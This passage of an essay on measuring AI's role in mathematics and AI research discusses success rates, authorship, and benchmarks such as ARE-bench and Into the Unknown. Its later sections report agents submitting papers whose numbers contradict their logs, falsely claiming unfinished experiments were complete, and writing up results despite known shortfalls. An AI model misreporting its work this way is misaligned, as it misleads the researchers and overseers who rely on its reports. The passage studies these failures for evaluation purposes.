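The significance number has a different weakness. People assign it after seeing the result, so excitement about a solution can affect it. Epoch AI avoids this by setting its tiers before anyone has solved the problem. But a tier set in advance measures how much mathematicians want an answer, and the answer may teach them less than they hoped. Erdős's conjecture was equally famous whether it turned out to be true or false, but several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because it would probably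 have required new ideas with uses elsewhere.

### Failed attempts and forgotten papers

If one AI system solves five of the 100 open problems it tries and another solves five of 10,000, the first is much more useful to a mathematician with a particular question. But if their makers announce only the successes, nobody can tell the two systems apart.

In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 papers at once. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on the Guardian's coverage, says the papers offered solutions to about 300 open problems. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept when he saw that many of the problems he had been working on had been solved. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's system can do important mathematics across a wide area. To estimate its success rate, we would also need to know how many problems it tried and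 what the attempts cost.

Unreported failures matter less here than in the speedruns, because a proof found after 60 failed attempts is still valid. But omitting them distorts any conclusion about how reliable the system is, how much it costs to run, or how it compares with a rival.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives one of the few full counts. The researchers tried 700 problems that Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open. Experts graded 200 candidate answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but interpreted the question in a way Erdős clearly did not intend, often one that made it trivial. The project settled 13 problems. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five, 0.7% of the problems tried, seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that many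 of the 13 had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

OpenAI had run into the same trouble in October 2025, when one of its executives announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Campfyre describes the episode as an embarrassment for the company. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and can be difficult when the paper and the question use different terms, but it is a different skill from proving a theorem.

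A literature search can't fully rule out that a solution already existed. A model may reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying its source, which the DeepMind researchers call subconscious plagiarism. The risk is lower for problems that many experts have recently worked on, since someone would probably have known of a published solution. This is a good reason for Epoch AI to require evidence that mathematicians have tried to solve a problem.

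FrontierMath: Open Problems and First Proof both fix the list of problems in advance, so failures stay visible. In First Proof, for example, everyone could see which of the ten questions an entrant had missed. The drawback is that the sample is small, and the people who chose the problems were also judging what would make a good test.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark, which they think harms mathematics. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

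The medallists explain that solving a famous problem used to mark progress because anyone who did so had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas and connecting them to the rest of the subject, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will settle whether statements are true faster than anyone can do this work, and will rush out the results without isolating the new methods or citing earlier ones. They also worry about students, who have traditionally developed their skills on problems that an AI may now solve first. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

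The most recent results partly support the medallists. Alpöge released the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a readable version. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt to produce one ran to over 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer "why?" at all. But by the end of November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published an explanation of the central steps, so understanding may only have been delayed.

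How much mathematicians learn also varies from one result to another. The mathematician Geordie Williamson, quoted by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, contrasts two of Alpöge's results. He says mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The résult a month later on Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s with a special pattern, was a huge advance but gave no clue to how it had been achieved. A benchmark that counts solved problems would treat the two alike.

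Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a way to get it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that their temperament is wrong.

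Two other replies appeared together in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and sees a machine-checked proof as another such tool. The Riemann hypothesis supports his case. Many papers prove results that assume the hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but finds the complaint odd from a profession that has long hired and promoted people by counting their papers.

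In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to explore mathematics, but against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

These replies are persuasive about whether AI companies should solve open problems, but they do less to answer the medallists' point about benchmarks. When a person solves a famous problem, we can infer that they understand the area well and could probably explain it, teach it and pose good new questions. An AI system may turn out to be good at all these things too, but nobody has shown that we can infer this from the problems it solves, so they need separate tests.

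### Who is the author?

OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When a post on the blog Computational Complexity named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the same blog, Lance Fortnow accepts this for the OpenAI paper and compares it to the discovery of the Higgs boson, where the author line names a collaboration and nearly 3,000 people are listed at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the paper in a journal. One reader suspected that OpenAI left out the names as marketing.

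Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Most publishers would not accept that, because they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, also reserves authorship for people. One of its authors, Michael Harris, concedes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that this is a political position, not one that follows from the meaning of "author". He was answering mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI that produces a valid proof could deserve the credit.

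Fortnow's rule is that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it. Someone who uses a public model to solve a problem, even with one prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not name the company as an author. The rule is easy to apply, but the same proof from the same model would have a different author if it were produced a few months later, after the release. He also imagines a researcher who works with a student by email and then learns that the student was only pasting the messages into ChatGPT. The student shouldn't be an author, yet it would feel strange for the researcher to claim the paper alone.

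The companies may also owe credit to people who never appear in the process. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's Codex for some of that work, accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research and copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied accessing the pair's work but, according to The Guardian, could not rule out that data from his use of its products had helped improve the model.

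If a model was trained on a mathematician's private conversations, its training data may include an idea that is new to every reader of the final paper. The usual checks can't detect this form of contamination. A literature search covers only published work, and a training cut-off helps only if outsiders know what the training data contain.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. About half of new mathematics papers already disclosed AI contributions by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The statement in *Tight Query Depth of Recursive Randomized Greedy MIS* is a good example because it names the models, identifies the one observation that mattered and mentions earlier discussions with GPT-5.4 Pro whose output the authors did not use. However,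 disclosure statements in papers can't cover projects that never led to a paper.

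## OpenAI's internal records: how much research agents do without people

Most research work, such as repairing scripts, watching training runs overnight and plotting results, never leads to a paper with a disclosure statement. Researchers at AI companies now hand much of this work to agents, and this leaves detailed records. OpenAI based two reports on its own records, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

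According to the update, in October agents working on their own completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers wanted done, which makes them more realistic than a Kaggle contest but harder to interpret.

### From session records to success rates

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether the coding agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

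The human times are estimates and could be far off, because nobody timed people doing the same tasks by hand. METR's first estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun were too low by a factor of 1.58. If OpenAI's were too low by the same factor, its two-to-four-hour tasks would take people about three to six hours, and the agents would be better than they look.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are unlikely to be typical, because it is easier to tell whether a script runs than whether an analysis reached the right conclusion.

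The two reports also count success differently. September's rates include tasks on which people helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. November's headline figures cover only what agents did alone. The rates therefore don't form a single series from January to October.

Agents do far better at some kinds of work than others. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

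| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference code (software that runs finished models) | 25% |

How much labour an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to find its failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task if the agent has failed. With a 23% success rate, the person spends an average of 2.8 hours, which is hardly less than without the agent. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the average at 46% is 3.1 hours, slightly more than without the agent. Checking takes considerable effort at OpenAI, because work that looks finished can contain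 mistakes that need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Someone who can tolerate only a few failures would choose a higher threshold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam finds that projections from METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of task a model can complete, are 33 times longer. Some gap is expected because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, but one this large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's hours as hours of ordinary research.

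### Which tasks people delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. The effect could be large. For example, agents might always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, without ever improving. If researchers came to trust them with more monitoring, and its share of delegated tasks grew from a tenth to half, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 52%.

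Part of the rise in the success rate may have come from a change in the mix of tasks. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in agents' work on technical help and monitoring, the two types with the highest success rates in the table. But it also found researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate and hide some of the improvement. Agents got much better on fixed tests during the same months, so it would be surprising if the mix explained most of a doubling. Recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks would give a better estimate of how much the agents improved.

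OpenAI also sells the agents it is measuring, and it both defines success and runs the classifier. In September it used its own measurements to announce that it had met a public goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The 25% figure for inference code suggests that it isn't publishing only flattering results, but outsiders can't check the results by reclassifying the sessions.

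Some outside checking is possible. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal work and, according to Infobae, estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This measures the effect on progress directly, but AI's share is hard to separate from other causes. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so readers still have to trust much of the review without being able to check it.

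### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked the staff behind two recent models where the key ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

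These are people's recollections of their own work, and an idea that emerges from a long conversation may have no single owner. Researchers may give too much credit to themselves or to a product their employer sells. Still, the change between the two models is interesting because it appeared in only one group. If staff were just repeating a company line, they would probably all have given the same answer.

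Researchers generally thought they were still better than agents at judging which directions were worth pursuing. One had no confidence that this advantage would last long.

In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep advanced coding agents for three months. This is strong evidence that researchers find the agents useful. But people would also give up a lot to keep their computers, so we can't infer from this who is responsible for the discoveries.

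### Time, interventions and importance

Running time is the easiest part of an agent's contribution to measure. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every day of human work. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach also adds a full workday, so this isn't equivalent to tripling the staff.

Counting interventions gives a better idea of how closely people supervise, and some controlled studies log every one. But a count gives every intervention the same weight. Suppose an agent spends 20 hours refining a new training method and reports that it raises accuracy by three points. A researcher glances at the results and asks, "Does the baseline use the same learning rate?" It doesn't, and when the agent retrains the baseline at the same rate, the gain disappears and the project ends. In another 20-hour run,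 a researcher approves 15 requests to install software and changes nothing else about the run.

| | One question about the baseline | Fifteen approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Interventions | 1 | 15 |
| Likely result if the agent had needed no reply | A false discovery | The same finding, sooner |

The person spent much more time and stepped in much more often in the run with the approvals. But the other run depended far more on what a person did, even though the agent worked alone for over 99.9% of it.

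Measures of the agents' work have the same problem. OpenAI found that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the tokens that agents produce, which fits its view that people still set the priorities. But planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made every decision, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while writing the code for it may take thousands of lines.

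To estimate how much a remark mattered, researchers could restart the agent from just before it, leave the remark out and see whether the agent still finds the faulty baseline. If it does in nine of ten restarts, the remark only saved time, but if it never does, the remark was decisive. This would take a lot of compute for long runs, but it is possible with a saved agent session and has never been possible with a human team. The same test could apply to Codex's suggestion for GPT-6.2 Astra, if OpenAI could find out whether the researcher would have thought of the change anyway.

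### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. Sol had to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, launch the training script and check that it ran properly. OpenAI showed a partly redacted copy of the prompt.

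The claim sounds like a full version of PostTrainBench, where agents receive neither training data nor starter code. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that without Sol, this would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

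Saving that much work is impressive, and adapting a training recipe to another model can go wrong in many ways. But the recipe contains the research decisions, such as what data to use and what behaviour to reward, and most of those came from people or earlier projects. The existing files supplied much of what the vague prompt left out, so the prompt's vagueness is less remarkable than it seems.

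The disclosure also covers only one success. In the November figures, agents completed only 35% of training-launch requests without help. To judge how reliably Sol could do this, we would need to know how many launches failed, how often people stepped in, and how Luna compared with a version that researchers trained themselves. OpenAI also reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal index of self-improvement tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. That is broader evidence than one training run, but OpenAI designed and scored this test too.

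### A list of research tasks

An overall success rate is easier to interpret if we know which parts of research it covers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of research tasks modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague, with tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running systems, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI used these categories to classify its agents' tokens.

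Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it. The ratings are judgements, like the autonomy letters for mathematical results, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. But tasks are rated separately, so a model can get a 4 for monitoring and a 1 for choosing what to study.

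Averaging the ratings would lose that advantage. If 55 of 60 tasks were fully automated and the other five, all decisions about direction, were rated 1, the average would be 4.7 even though people would still control what the research was about. Epoch AI also notes that the list describes how people work now. AI systems might not need to write summary memos for each other, for example, and could make progress in ways the list doesn't include.

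Anthropic has already built an index on the scale, presented in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Anthropic based its measurements on Slack messages and other internal records. Its 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, and a person may correct the model along the way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

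### Measuring the organisation instead of the agent

In March 2026, before any of these reports, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside groups to track. Several of these metrics address weaknesses in the session data:

- **Randomised trials** compare people and AI on research tasks. Random assignment would remove the effect of researchers choosing which tasks to delegate.
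- **Researchers' time** shows where human effort goes. If coding hours fall while checking hours rise, automation has moved some of the work instead of removing it.
- **AI use in high-stakes decisions** comes closest to measuring importance, because it concentrates on the choices that matter most.
- **Capital share** is the part of research spending that goes on things like computing power instead of people.

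OpenAI's spending figures show why capital share is useful but ambiguous. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Eight hours of human work would cost half as much, $1,200, at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for speedrun contestants. This spending suggests that agents have become a major part of research. But capital share would also rise if researchers ran bigger experiments while people still did all the thinking.

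Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that no single metric is enough and recommend reading several metrics together. If AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Trials and careful reviews of past errors take the most effort, so companies will probably start with headcounts, computing budgets and surveys, which are less informative about who contributed what.

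### ARE-bench: the next step in a real project

None of these metrics compares models on the same tasks. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to do this while keeping the tasks realistic. They recruited researchers, collected their sessions with agents, and turned 75 real requests into tests. A request might be to repair a failed experiment or restructure a paper.

Each task begins in the middle of a project. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that moment, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. The summary covers about ten earlier requests on average, and the workspace holds about 41 files. Lin and colleagues leave out plans the earlier agent had not carried out, which could reveal a solution.

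A hidden checklist then determines whether the work is acceptable. Some items are stated in the request, and others are requirements a competent researcher would infer from the project. Lin and colleagues used the researcher's later complaints to make these unstated requirements more precise, but left out personal preferences and any demands that arose only afterwards. They also tested the AI judge with an empty submission and a convincing fake, both of which should score badly.

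In one task, a training program for a model called CylindFormer had failed, and two attempted repairs both got it running again. One passed all 20 checks. The other passed only 16 because it changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors, contrary to the paper the project was following. A classifier that checked only whether training had resumed would count both as successes, although the second repair had replaced the method under study.

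The main score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 66.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Sol's lead over Opus equals about seven tasks. The models differed by up to 40.4 points on the main score but only 13.1 points on the share of individual checks passed, partly because small differences on each check compound over a task. With 16 independent checks, an agent that passes each one 97.5% of the time would complete 67% of tasks, and one that passes each 92% of the time would complete only 26%. The main score makes sense if one broken requirement ruins the work, but it exaggerates the difference between models if a researcher could fix the fault in a minute.

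Agents score much higher when the grading ignores the project's history. Three models each completed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general standards. When they added requirements from earlier instructions and existing files, the scores fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some fall was inevitable, since extra checks can only lower a score of this kind, so the new gap between the models is more informative. Designing experiments and running them were both among the three hardest stages for every model.

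Because the tasks stay the same, a higher score next year can't come from researchers delegating easier work. But people made the earlier decisions and chose what to ask for next, so a score of 66.2% is not the share of a project that Sol could do alone. Lin and colleagues also kept only requests whose completion they could check from the record, much as OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes in September. A request to decide whether to continue a disappointing project for another month would be hard to include in either dataset.

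## Shadow evaluations and Into the Unknown: expert judgement without a single metric

Two studies from 2026 test agents on decisions that ARE-bench leaves out, such as when to abandon an idea. Each asks agents for a complete research paper, which is graded by the standards of scientists who know the question. In the first study, the scientists reviewed the papers themselves. In the second, they set out their standards beforehand and a language model applied them.

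### Shadowing an unpublished paper

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues introduced what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if for a conference. As in a rediscovery test, people have already worked on the problem, but the agent doesn't have to match their score and can't have read their answer.

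The shadow evaluations used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper examines whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its parameters that researchers can measure, combine and use to control it. The other paper concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. When new data differ too much from earlier data, its predictions get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound only when accuracy had dropped, without seeing the correct answers for the new data.

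Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and the open web. The papers' authors gave these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

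An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject".

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

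Fixing that bug was the first of three human interventions. When the original five days ended, the agents' own reviewer still rated the drafts as weak rejects, and the researchers added 24 hours. Finally, they asked for a more readable rewrite because the papers were almost impossible to follow. None of these interventions gave the agents a research idea, though the last two probably improved the papers. Both papers still exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

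### Good first ideas, dropped early

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first showed some basic positive results. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.

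Small tests use little compute, but they miss real effects. Suppose two of an agent's six ideas would work, and each small test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. If the agent drops every idea that fails its test, it will discard both good ideas about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A careful researcher would treat a failed small test as weak evidence and retest the best ideas with a larger one.

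The TabPFN agent instead concluded that nothing inside the model could provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since the agent had tried only a few signals. The task may have contributed to this error, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

The agents could also send drafts to a separate reviewing agent and three outside AI review tools, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

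Both agents had money left when they stopped. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs ended at $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how long research takes, and don't account for how much more they could do in the same time.

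A reader pointed out below AI as Normal Technology's essay on the study that it tests the scaffold as well as the model, because managing a budget and deciding when to stop depend on both. Kirgis and colleagues had partly addressed this by repeating the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But the researchers judged that its experiments were again too small and that it contributed nothing new.

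Asking Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs did not help much either. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is close to the mistake it was supposed to prevent.

### Two papers, and reviewers who knew

Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail both times in 49% of such studies. The study is more informative about how the agents failed. Neither paper came close to a weak accept, and the same faults appeared in both projects and with both models. The study did not include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in this kind of research.

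The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which could have affected their judgement. In a side comment marked as unsuitable for a real review, for example, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An outside reviewer would not have had their own paper on the question to compare it with.

This probably didn't decide the result. The main complaints were about hand-picked traits, too little data and a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, and none of them depends on preferring a different method. The AI review tools, which had no competing paper, produced many of the same complaints. A better test would give outside researchers the same question and the same six days, then mix their papers with the agents' and remove the names. It would also show how much anyone can do in six days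 on a problem that took the original authors months.

### Why blind peer review is a weak alternative

Submitting the agents' papers to a conference would remove this bias, because the reviewers wouldn't know who wrote them. But conference decisions are very noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

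The two figures fit together if a conference accepts about a quarter of its papers. Out of 1,000 submissions, each committee accepts 250, but only 125 are accepted by both. Each also accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 papers. Committees choosing at random would both accept about 63 of the same papers. Reviewers therefore recognise quality to some extent, but one acceptance is not strong evidence of it.

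The best-known test of this kind used The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its developers submitted three of its papers for double-blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, researchers give The AI Scientist a general topic, and it surveys the literature, generates hypotheses, discards those that aren't novel, runs the experiments and writes the paper. It therefore chooses its own question, which agents in the shadow evaluations could not do. But workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, and luck could have played a large part in one pass out of three.

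The developers did report all three attempts. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, were equally open about their system. Three of its four projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. If they had announced only the acceptance, readers would not have known about the three failures.

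It can also be unclear how much of an accepted paper is the system's own work. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that a system called Carl got three of four papers through double-blind review, "with varying levels of human input". NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line, so they may not find out whether the experiments took place as described, and an agent could do well by writing convincingly about work it hasn't done.

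### Turning a scientist's standards into a checklist

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) check for this in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October. They recruited ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies. Some aim to beat an existing method on a known measure, such as by reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. In that study, the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

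The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that covers the direction, what the agent must keep unchanged and what would count as success. It submits a paper with the supporting code and logs. There is no time limit. If an agent stops early without judging its work complete, the researchers restart it, up to five times.

A rubric is a list of conditions, written in advance, against which someone grades a piece of work. Lee and colleagues use two rubrics for each study to decide whether a submission meets three conditions:

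- Integrity means that the work is honest and traceable. Every number in the paper must match the logs, for instance.
- Completeness means that the submission contains everything the task requires, such as training logs and a plan dated before the experiments.
- Sufficiency means that the results meet the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up.

Of the 135 submissions from nine agents, 114 failed the integrity condition, only one met the completeness condition, and none met the sufficiency condition, so none met all three. The table shows six of the nine agents. The direction rubric covers both completeness and sufficiency.

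| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers with full integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 |

Strict grading explains much of the zero. A submission must get the highest rating on every item. If 90% of the items were enough, 12 submissions would meet the sufficiency condition. The most common fault on the direction rubric was inadequate files or records, which affected 128 submissions. A human author could supply some of these after an email from the editor. The 83 submissions that missed the scientist's scientific targets are better evidence of a research problem. We also don't know how people would do, because nobody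 has carried out these follow-ups yet. Many published papers might fail at least one item.

### Careless or dishonest?

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed on integrity as "not honest", which is too strong for many of them. The most common faults were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions) and numbers that contradicted the evidence (85), and carelessness can cause both. False claims of completed work (68) are more serious, but they need not be deliberate either. In one run, Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished, but took the list of experiments from its launch script instead of its original plan. The program therefore reported 41 out of 41 complete when four planned experiments had never started.

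Opus 4.8 failed the integrity condition on all 15 of its papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when the same model worked on their two questions. They looked for results that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to support a more attractive conclusion, and instead saw agents start with marketable claims and then drop them. The main agent, which they had told to double-check its assistants' work, also caught all five cases of invented or misreported results that the researchers found. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can report a negative finding openly and still keep poor records.

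To understand the failures, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised a shortfall but didn't fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed the efficiency target and done worse than the old one on three further materials, then wrote the paper anyway. Something very similar happened in the shadow evaluations. Among runs by the same agent, there was no meaningful link between running time and the share of items passed.

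### A judge that also competed

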